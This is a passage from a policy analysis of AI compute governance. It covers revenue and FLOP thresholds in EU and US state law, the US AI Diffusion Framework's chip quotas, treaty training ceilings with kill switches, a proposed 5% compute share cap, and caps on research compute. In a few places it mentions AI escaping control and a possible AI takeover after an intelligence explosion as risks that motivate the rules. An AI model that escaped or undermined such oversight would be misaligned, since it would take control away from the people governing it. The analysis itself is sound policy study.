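If a bust meant that nobody could afford to train a model within a factor of ten of the record for two years, the threshold would cover no new models in that time, even if one company did nearly all the remaining training. The regulator could base the threshold on the largest run of the past year instead of the largest ever, but the threshold might then drop and suddenly cover companies that had done nothing new.

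The bigger difficulty for thresholds that rise with the frontier is that some abilities appear at a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a weapon. It is just as dangerous after a competitor trains one with 10^28 FLOP, but the threshold would stop covering new models of its size. Those new models would also be more capable than the old one, because methods improve.

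Current law already mixes the two approaches. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but uses a fixed compute threshold to identify them. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and told the Department of Technology to recommend definitions that keep up with the frontier. It also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. A state could keep a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities and add one that moves with the frontier for the most demanding audits, though it would have to maintain both.

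California's review also has to consider whether developers can tell before training which rules will apply. If the threshold changes during a six-month run, a company could start below it and finish above it, or the reverse. Applying the threshold in force on the day training starts would solve this, as long as regulators could verify the date.

### Whether triggers affect concentration

The duties could make it harder for new companies to compete. If tests, reports and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Europe's maximum fines are also proportionally larger for small companies. The start-up could be fined up to €15 million, perhaps a third of its revenue, and the larger company up to 3%. This is a worst case, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

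The American revenue test removes most of this burden. A small developer above 10^26 FLOP in California mainly has to publish a simple report, disclose incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that could pay $210 million for a training run can probably meet these requirements. The EU's threshold is more of a problem because many companies can afford a $21 million training run, and the cost will fall as chips get cheaper.

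Rules without a compute threshold may burden small companies more. The EU requires nearly all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't done so. The requests suggest how many companies a rule can reach without a threshold, though they don't show that any of these companies is struggling with the cost.

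The laws mostly make the leading developers more open. That can be valuable, because outsiders can't object to a danger they don't know about. But California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the state's law mainly makes existing practice compulsory and more consistent. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The EU has much stronger powers. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion for a company that turns over €50 billion, and losing access to the European market could cost more.

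These powers still have little to do with concentration. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with little human supervision, or escapes control. Doubling prices, cutting off a competitor or using models to lobby against every new tax would not meet this definition. The Illinois law also covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a government that trained its own models would have no duties under it.

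The reports on internal use could help a little if a company kept its best model to itself, as Cotra and Forethought fear. A large developer in California would still have to tell the state about any catastrophic risk it had assessed, but the public wouldn't see the report, and the developer wouldn't have to share the model with anyone.

So the triggers probably do little to restrain the leaders or, outside Europe, to burden new companies. This is a judgement based on how the rules should work. California's law has been in effect for less than a year and the Illinois and New York laws haven't started, so nobody has been able to measure how they affect competition.

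### Thresholds on companies

Epoch AI's article with the Google DeepMind writers suggests that governments could regulate organisations as well as individual models. This would avoid some arguments about which compute to count. The American laws go partway, since their heaviest duties depend on both a model and a company's revenue. These invented companies, all of which operate in Europe and California, show what the combination covers:

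| Company | Largest training run | Revenue last year | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? | California's extra duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $30 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small developer | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud company with a quarter of the world's compute | None | $200 billion | No | No | No |

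The start-up avoids California's extra duties although its model is as large as the leader's. The exemption makes sense if it is meant to spare companies that can't afford the work, but investors may have given the start-up billions. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose annual revenue grew from $400 million to $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until 2028.

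As with caps on ownership, affiliates can determine whether a company exceeds the threshold. California and Illinois add the revenue of companies that control the developer, or that it controls, to the developer's own. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as large, but one in which that company has a 27% stake might not. Illinois also treats a joint venture, or a group acting in concert, as a single person, so several companies can't escape the threshold simply by pooling their money in a new company with no revenue of its own. This closes one of the gaps that worried limitarianism's critics.

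The cloud company is the most important case for concentration, but no law in the table covers its compute. A threshold on a company's total compute would cover it. For example, any company that owned or used more than a million H100-equivalents might have to report its large customers and give a reason whenever it refused to serve one. Such a threshold would also cover a developer that ran a million copies of a modest model. Unlike training thresholds, it would require a reliable count of chips.

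A company threshold would miss the small developer in the table, which has only $20 million in revenue and a few thousand rented chips. The company's size would matter very little if its model could help someone make a weapon.

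## The quotas and shares of the US AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule published a week before President Biden left office, set ceilings on how much compute countries and companies could have. The Bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, could set limits for most of the world because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology.

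The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could have almost as many chips as they liked. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for 22 countries and Macau, including China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in a middle group, with these limits:

| Who owns the chips | Limit in the middle group | Roughly, in H100s |
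|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers in one country, all together | 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if their government gives the US security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| One buyer placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| An approved company from the middle group | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 |
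| An approved company from an allied country | 25% of its own chips in the whole group, 7% in any one country | Depends on the company |

### The quota for ordinary buyers

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could fill its quota with 22,000 of them.

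The quota applied to a country's running total of chips over three years, not to each year separately. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota, and refuse them afterwards. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that chips delivered before 2025 didn't count. Chips that broke or left the country stopped counting.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the small-order exception at about 1,700 high-end chips per buyer. These orders needed no licence, and the Bureau counted only licensed chips towards the quota. Thirty unrelated universities and companies could therefore have imported about 51,000 chips in one year, more than their country's three-year quota. But the limit applied to each buyer's ultimate parent, so a company couldn't get more exempt chips by ordering through subsidiaries.

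The Bureau meant the quota to give buyers in the middle group enough compute to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but too little to develop the most advanced ones. It feared that those models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks if somebody stole or misused them.

The quota was generous for January 2025. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days. Perkins Coie estimates that such a run would have used about twice the compute behind the most advanced models of the time. A country that received its whole quota at once and put it in one data centre could have trained a model with more compute than any before it. The quota would keep a country behind the frontier only if many buyers shared the chips, or if the leaders moved far ahead before the country had them all.

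### Percentages for cloud companies

A cloud company from an allied country could apply for approval to build data centres across most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips, measured by TPP, in allied countries including the United States. It could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group, so it needed at least four such countries to place the remaining 25%. An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States.

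These are own-share limits because they restrict how a company divides its chips between countries, regardless of how many chips other companies have. A company with 90% of the world's compute could have complied by putting its data centres in the right countries.

Together, though, they set a minimum ratio of compute between countries. If each approved company keeps at least three chips in allied countries for every one in the middle group, then the companies combined do too. American companies would also have at least seven times as much compute in the United States as in any one middle-group country, since 50% is about seven times 7%. The ratio for all compute could be lower, because ordinary buyers and approved local companies had separate limits.

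Suppose an American company owned 4 million H100s. It could have put 280,000 of them in India, 5.6 times India's own quota of 50,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips exported to approved companies wouldn't count against the host country's quota. Five companies of this size could have put 1.4 million chips in India, and ordinary Indian buyers could still have bought the full 50,000.

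Approved companies from the middle group, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates, had fixed limits instead. The Bureau set these limits about 12 months behind the compute it expected the most advanced models to need. This resembles a frontier-connected threshold, except that the Bureau forecast the frontier three years ahead instead of measuring it. Each company had its own limit, so three operating in one country could have had 960,000 H100s between them by 2027, about 19 times the country's quota.

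So the quota mattered mostly to buyers that the United States hadn't approved. The Bureau intended this to encourage companies to meet the security conditions for approval.

### How the quota would have shrunk

The next table shows how the limits compare if the world's compute triples every year, as it roughly did in 2025, and an American cloud company always owns a fifth of the total. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are illustrations, not forecasts.

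| Date | World total (H100-equivalents) | Country quota | Quota as a share of the world total | Limit for an approved local company | What the cloud company could put in one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 6.7 million | 50,000 | 0.75% | 40,000 | 93,000 |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 50,000 | 0.25% | 100,000 | 280,000 |
| End of 2026 | 60 million | 50,000 | 0.08% | 270,000 | 840,000 |
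| End of 2027 | 180 million | 50,000 | 0.03% | 320,000 | 2.5 million |

The world total grows 27-fold in three years, so the country's fixed quota loses 96% of its relative value. The local company's limit also falls behind, because it grows only eightfold. The cloud company's 7% limit stays at 1.4% of the world total, so it grows from less than twice the country's quota to about 50 times that quota.

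The Bureau planned to review the limits every year, but it had set figures only up to the end of 2027. If it had raised the quota in line with the world total, it would have allowed about 1.35 million H100s by then. Buyers in the middle group could have trained much more dangerous models with that many chips. The Bureau couldn't both preserve their share of the world total and keep them below a fixed threshold of danger.

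### Who gained power

The US government gained the most direct power, because anyone who wanted to exceed the quota needed its approval and had to keep meeting its conditions. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes an earlier deal that shows what the government could obtain in return for approval. To get Nvidia chips, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The deal took months to negotiate, and US officials wanted the new rule to replace such negotiations with standard conditions.

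The largest cloud companies gained too, because their limits grew with their total compute. Under the 7% limit, a company with 4 million chips could put 280,000 in India, while one with 100,000 could put 7,000 there. A new American company that wanted to build mainly in India couldn't have met that limit. It could instead have applied for the same fixed limit as an approved Indian company, which didn't depend on the company's size.

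Countries in the middle group would still have had access to a lot of compute. Their hospitals and businesses could have rented it from foreign companies to run models, either in their own country or over the internet. But the rule forbade approved companies from training models above its 10^26 FLOP threshold in those countries, or renting chips to customers based there for such training, unless the Bureau agreed.

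Renting compute gives a country less control than owning it. If an American company runs most of the data centres in a country, the company can decide which local customers to serve first in a shortage. The host government has some leverage, since it controls the land, electricity and permits. The framework tried to limit that leverage by requiring approved companies to have procedures for preventing anyone from seizing their chips.

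ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the quota was also the same for every country in the group. India got one chip for every 28,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. An equal quota would make sense if all that mattered were how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, but much less sense if the quota was supposed to let each country benefit from AI.

Someone who, like Egan, wants the United States to stay ahead could call all this a success. The rule looks much worse to someone worried about concentrated power, because it protected the lead of the country that already had the most compute and didn't limit how much that country's largest companies could own.

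### Objections and replies

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. According to the Carnegie commentary, Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also made a serious argument that countries tired of American quotas would buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei instead.

US officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei didn't seem to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were smuggling in foreign chips because they couldn't get enough at home. This reply was good for 2025 but weaker for the whole life of the quota because, as the Carnegie Endowment commentary notes, American leverage could weaken as China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers. The quota would also have shrunk each year relative to the world total, giving countries more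 reason to look for another supplier just as one was becoming available.

Another objection was that the rule could harm diplomatic relations, because it could look like an attempt to keep American companies dominant at the expense of countries in the middle group. These included almost two dozen NATO members and India, which the United States wants as a partner against China. The commentary answers that the rule would mainly affect the few countries that could afford very large data centres. That fairly describes the immediate effects, but a country that can't afford one today may still object to a foreign government deciding whether it can build one later.

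The rule also had supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a congressional committee on China. Some saw it mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. A quota helps because a country that can import only 50,000 chips can't pass on 500,000. But licensing and inspections can also help, and they don't require the same limit for every country.

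### What replaced the rule

None of these predictions was properly tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Eight months later, the formal rescission still hadn't happened, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, so the quotas and percentages were still in the regulations but unenforced.

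The administration turned to separate deals. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies. Each year's imports would be ten times the old quota, though the comparison is misleading because approved companies had separate limits. G42 would get 300,000 chips over three years, slightly fewer than the 320,000 H100s it could have had as an approved company, but the newer chips are more than twice as powerful.

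The Emirates also promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own. This is a relative condition, since more compute in the Emirates requires more in the United States.

A relative limit replaced a near-total ban on selling one class of chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since 15 January 2026, lets the Bureau review applications to sell these chips to China case by case. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. A seller may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the limit in TPP instead of units, which is equivalent for a single model of chip.

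The seller must also show that its exports won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would receive 25% of the money from these sales, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing helps collect this share.

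Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers. It could then apply to send up to 500,000 to China, though the Bureau can still refuse. That is ten times as many as ordinary buyers in India could have imported under the old quota. If Nvidia sells another 200,000 H200s in the United States, the limit for China rises by 100,000. The limit will stop rising if American customers buy only newer chips.

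The limit doesn't guarantee that the United States has twice as much compute as China. The real ratio could be much higher, because American companies can buy newer chips that China can't. Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, which the limit doesn't count, would lower the ratio.

The Bureau says it wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and a relative limit suits that purpose. Such a limit does much less to prevent dangers that depend on a fixed amount of compute. With 500,000 H200s in one place, a Chinese developer could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, even if American companies had twice as many.

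## Proposals to cap compute outright

The January 2025 quotas let the United States ration chips for other countries while its own companies kept growing. Several proposals would restrict those companies too. Some would ban the largest training runs by treaty, one would set a limit at 5% of all AI compute, and one would limit how much of its compute a company may use to make its models more capable.

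### Treaty ceilings on training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them specify an amount of compute: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the levels that Koopmanschap and Barten list, with speeds converted to H100s.

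| Proposal | Prohibited training run | Licensed or monitored run | Prohibited speed | Licensed or monitored speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 after the main run | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
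| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The first entry makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, but say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. They also propose a hard limit, a "pause button" that would stop training above a critical amount of compute. A panel of experts would revise the number regularly, and could lower it when a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute.

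The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Grok 4's training run was 500 times Scher's ceiling and half the 10^27 FLOP ceiling that Miotti and Aguirre propose. If the largest runs have kept growing four- or fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, one probably passed that higher ceiling around the start of 2026.

The speed limits can matter more than the limits on total FLOP. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a machine at Miotti's speed limit would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's would need nine and a half months. The effect of a speed limit also depends on what it covers. If Miotti's limit applied to all the compute a company used, OpenAI would have to give up more than 99% of its compute, but if it applied to each data centre, OpenAI could keep it all by spreading it across a few hundred buildings.

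All four proposals aim mainly to prevent catastrophes, especially people losing control of AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues also worry about weapons, cyberattacks and economic disruption. None of the four bases its ceiling on how much compute would let one company dominate others, and a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would do little to prevent that. A training run of that size costs about $2 billion at the rental price used earlier, so only a few companies could afford to train the largest legal model, and one of them could still own most of the world's chips.

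Scher's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs would do more to reduce concentration, though that is not its purpose. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer, could complete a run of that size in about five days, so many universities could train a model with as much compute as any company. The biggest companies could still run far more copies of their models.

### Power for the enforcer

A treaty like this needs someone who can stop a forbidden training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips with built-in limits, licences to use them, and production quotas for chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the other three proposals include kill switches, and add that inspectors could cut the power to a whole data centre as a last resort. They do not say who would run such a system.

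Whoever enforced a compute cap might have more power than any AI company has now. An official who could switch off one country's chips and leave another's running could decide which country led in AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about a plan for American regulation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because nobody explains how to keep the officials with the kill switch honest.

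The best argument for a numerical limit is that it gives officials less discretion than most alternatives. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares limits on compute with a system in which assessors judge how risky each company is. A government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule applies equally to all the leading companies, and if an official lets one of them break it, the corruption is easier to prove.

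Applying the same limit to every company works well against favouritism between companies, but less well when the government has its own AI programme. Suppose every company may use only 15% of its compute for research, and the government exempts a national laboratory with 500,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, 15% of OpenAI's compute was about 261,000 H100-equivalents, so the laboratory could use nearly twice as much for research. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the government too. A treaty could also require several countries to agree before anyone used a kill switch.

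### A 5% line

Greg Jensen, a chief investment officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, told the technology news site The Information in September 2026 that a company with more than about 5% of US or global AI compute should face extra supervision, as the largest banks do. According to 杨's Chinese report on the interview, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管* (2026), Jensen was also open to capping how much compute a company may hold, which he likened to position limits in financial markets.

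HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that Bridgewater has been discussing its ideas with politicians of both parties. A paper by Jensen, Bridgewater's chief executive Nir Bar Dea and other executives proposes the 5% line for supervision alongside a 35% tax on AI use, which they estimate could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. Bridgewater says it would have to pay the tax and follow the rules itself, but it also stands to gain because it invests in AI, and $600 billion of government purchases would tend to raise share prices. Citizens who owned those shares might be less willing to support a cap that made the companies smaller.

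These interests don't make the 5% line a bad idea. A hard cap could even hurt Bridgewater's investments in the largest companies, which may be one reason the paper emphasises supervision.

Who would be above the line depends on what the law counts. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| What the law counts | World total (H100-equivalents) | 5% line | Companies above the line |
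|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, out of all chips sold | 20.2 million | 1.01 million | Google, and probably Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Compute used by developers, out of all chips sold | 20.2 million | 1.01 million | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| Compute used, if 16 million chips are running | 16 million | 800,000 | The same three and Meta |
| Compute used, if 12 million chips are running | 12 million | 600,000 | The same four and SpaceXAI |

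The other four large owners average over 11% each, but the smallest of them could be well below that average. Counting only US compute would lower the threshold. If the United States has 72% of the chips, 5% of the US total is about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

A threshold of 5% seems fairly cautious if it only triggers supervision. A bank counts as systemically important at an average share of 1.3%, and the same share of compute would be about 260,000 H100-equivalents. The 5% threshold would leave out many medium-sized companies, but it would cover a cloud company that trains no models, which no current AI law does.

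### What a hard cap would cost

A hard 5% cap would be much more disruptive. It would require at least twenty holders, and the five largest owners would have to give up nearly half of the world's AI compute, about 9.3 million H100-equivalents. At $20,000 each, those would sell for about $190 billion. If the buyers all started with no compute, it would take at least ten of them to absorb that much without any exceeding the cap.

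A government could avoid forced sales by banning companies above the cap from buying more chips until their shares fell. If the world's compute tripled every year, Google's share would drop from 25% to 5% in about a year and a half. But the total probably wouldn't triple without the largest buyers. The top five's share grew from 63% to 71% in two years, so they must have acquired more than 71% of the compute added. If they all stopped buying for a year, everyone else would have to increase their compute from 5.9 million H100-equivalents to 46 million for the total to triple.

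Critics could also say that a cap sacrifices economies of scale. Google spreads the cost of designing its TPUs over several million chips, and a company limited to one million couldn't do that with chips for its own use alone. But it could also sell its chips to others, and it would still have plenty of compute for training. With 1.01 million H100-equivalents, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in two weeks, or one of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

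Twenty companies with 5% of compute each could all train models up to the highest treaty ceiling every month. This is reassuring about efficiency but worrying for anyone concerned about losing control of AI.

### Separating data centres from developers

A government could let data centre companies stay large but forbid them from developing AI. Ramzanali proposes this as one of several reforms for Congress to consider after an AI crash. He calls it a Glass-Steagall for AI, after the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. He would also add utility-style regulation, which usually requires companies to serve all customers on fair terms.

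A cloud company that doesn't compete with its tenants has less reason to cut them off or copy their products. Separation also preserves most economies of scale, because no data centre company has to shrink. On both points, separation is better than a hard cap.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they are already partly separate from its owners. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, which together use 52% of the five leading developers' compute, would lose the advantage of planning chips, data centres and models together. Google might have to sell DeepMind, which could then find it harder to pay for its compute.

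Separating data-centre ownership from AI development wouldn't stop one company from owning every data centre, or one developer from renting them all. Utility rules could restrain the owner by controlling its prices, but they might help the developer if they required the owner to serve any paying customer. A law that separated the two businesses would still need to limit how much compute one developer could use.

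### A cap on research within each company

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes leaving companies free to acquire compute but limiting what they do with it. Each company would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its compute among serving customers, safety work, and research that makes its models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures. Capabilities research includes training better models, experimenting with new methods, running AI systems internally to help with either, and serving customer requests that the company later trains on.

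In their example, a company under no limit uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and about a fifth to serve customers. With a limit, it uses 20% for research and about half for customers. Larsen and Dean's newsletter version of the plan (2026) considers a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use it to agree on something more lasting.

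An earlier version from AI Futures Project would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. They would have to publish their safety results and most of the code. A company that secretly used the safety allocation to improve its models would therefore pay for work that also benefited its competitors. Publication could help smaller rivals catch up, which Dean and Larsen's cap doesn't do by itself.

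This table applies Dean and Larsen's percentages to three real developers, assuming they all start with 66% of their compute in research:

| Developer | Research compute at 66% | Research compute at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,150,000 | 261,000 |
| Anthropic | 785,000 | 179,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 406,000 | 92,000 |

OpenAI has 2.8 times as much research compute as SpaceXAI in both columns. If companies with *x* and *y* chips may each use a share *s* for research, the ratio of their research compute is *sx*/*sy* = *x*/*y*. The cap cuts every company's research compute by more than three-quarters but leaves the order unchanged. It also shrinks the gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI from 744,000 to 169,000, which would help if influence depends on gaps, as in Hirshleifer's alternative formula.

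A cap on compute could also slow the growth of a developer's lead. Suppose the leader's models double in ability three times a year and its rival's double twice, so the lead grows by one doubling a year. If a cap halved both rates, the lead would grow by one doubling every two years. The rival still wouldn't catch up, but governments and customers would have more time to respond.

The cap can change which company has the most research compute if companies start with different shares of their chips in research. Suppose one company uses 66% of its million chips for research and another uses 30% of its 1.2 million. The first has 660,000 research chips and the second has 360,000. A 15% cap would leave them with 150,000 and 180,000. The plan favours the company with the most total compute, usually one with a large business besides research. It could also reward a cloud company for renting out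 more chips if those chips counted towards its total.

The plan would most hurt new laboratories with no customers. A laboratory with 60,000 chips could use only 9,000 for research and would have to find another use for the remaining 51,000. Dean and Larsen discuss limiting the plan to companies at the frontier, which would solve most of this problem by exempting smaller developers.

The companies would also keep all their chips. If the cap ended, a company could immediately raise the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 66%, more than quadrupling its research compute. AI Futures Project raises the same danger for international agreements, where unused research capacity could build up for years and then lead to very rapid progress.

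### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now prefers to limit capabilities instead of compute. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). At the time, he considered two ways to slow progress, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. One was to limit the compute used for capabilities research, much as Dean and Larsen later proposed. The other was to stop models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

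In a second essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei chose the capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. He also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. A company with most of the world's compute could keep that compute under either rule, and an equal waiting period for every company would probably leave them in the same order.

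The new plan also gives officials more discretion than a percentage cap does, because a qualified agency could block a training run it judged unsafe. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but the agency's judgement would still be harder to check than a count of chips.

### Whether slowing down together is a cartel

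The companies that call for a slower pace could benefit from one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that leading developers lose money because they have to outspend each other on research. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Anthropic also had investors to please, since its shares had begun trading 11 days before the second essay, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes.

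The American Conservative compares the idea with the National Recovery Administration, a US agency of the 1930s that let industries agree among themselves to restrict competition. It also says nineteenth-century railways lobbied for published rates because these exposed cartel members that secretly offered discounts. The railway comparison points to a real problem with Dean and Larsen's plan. If companies published their research compute every two weeks, each could check whether its rivals were keeping a private agreement to spend less. Sending the detailed figures to a regulator, and publishing them later, would make such checks harder.

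The plan's defenders can reasonably argue that it differs from a cartel, which usually makes money by restricting supply. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute available to customers more than doubles, which should lower prices. Customers would wait longer for better models, though, and might gain less if companies responded by buying fewer chips. Congress could also set the limit itself, so companies would not need an exemption or private talks about how much research to do.

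A hard 5% cap would force the largest incumbents to sell most of their chips, so it is difficult to describe as a favour to them. But any of these rules could be drafted in a way that favours incumbents. Le Pogam warns that rules that apply only to companies with large legal teams let those companies write them. For example, large cloud companies might ask lawmakers to count only the chips in a single building, which would leave their total holdings unlimited.

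### Whether China would catch up

A slower pace in the United States could let China take the lead. In November, Amodei estimated that American developers were in most cases no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary and critique, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" mainly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first.

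But part of China's progress depends on America's. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, copy proven methods, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Each step up in ability also takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large part of its research compute slows a company less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

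The cap could leave the United States with only a thin lead over China, however. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, and Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to delay progress by about a year. Some of the lead should survive because the cap doesn't stop progress, but nobody could be confident of that. In an emergency, the government could lift the cap, and American companies could put their chips back into research within days. This reserve of chips would help protect the lead, although it also makes the plan fragile.

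Capping each company at 5% of the world's AI compute needn't reduce American compute, as long as the chips above the cap go to other American companies. The cap would hardly restrict China, because Chinese companies together own about 5.5% and each is well below the cap, although their government might be able to direct them all.

A fixed ceiling that only the United States obeyed would benefit China most, because American companies could no longer use their advantage in chips to train larger models. Chinese companies have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in under a month if pooled. They could then train a model above the limit while American companies with many times more compute stayed at it.

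## What a regulator must be able to measure

A limit on compute is only useful if someone can tell who has exceeded it. A company can check a fixed ceiling by counting its own chips, and an inspector can repeat the count. Most other limits require more information:

| Limit | Example | What the regulator must know besides the company's own amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | At most two million H100-equivalents | Nothing |
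| Own-share limit | At most 15% of a company's compute for research | What the company uses its chips for |
| Ratio cap | At most three times the next-largest holder | Which company is next-largest, and how much it has |
| Share cap | At most 5% of the world's compute | Everyone's total, including holders abroad who don't report |
| Frontier-connected threshold | Extra duties above a tenth of the largest training run | The size of the largest run |

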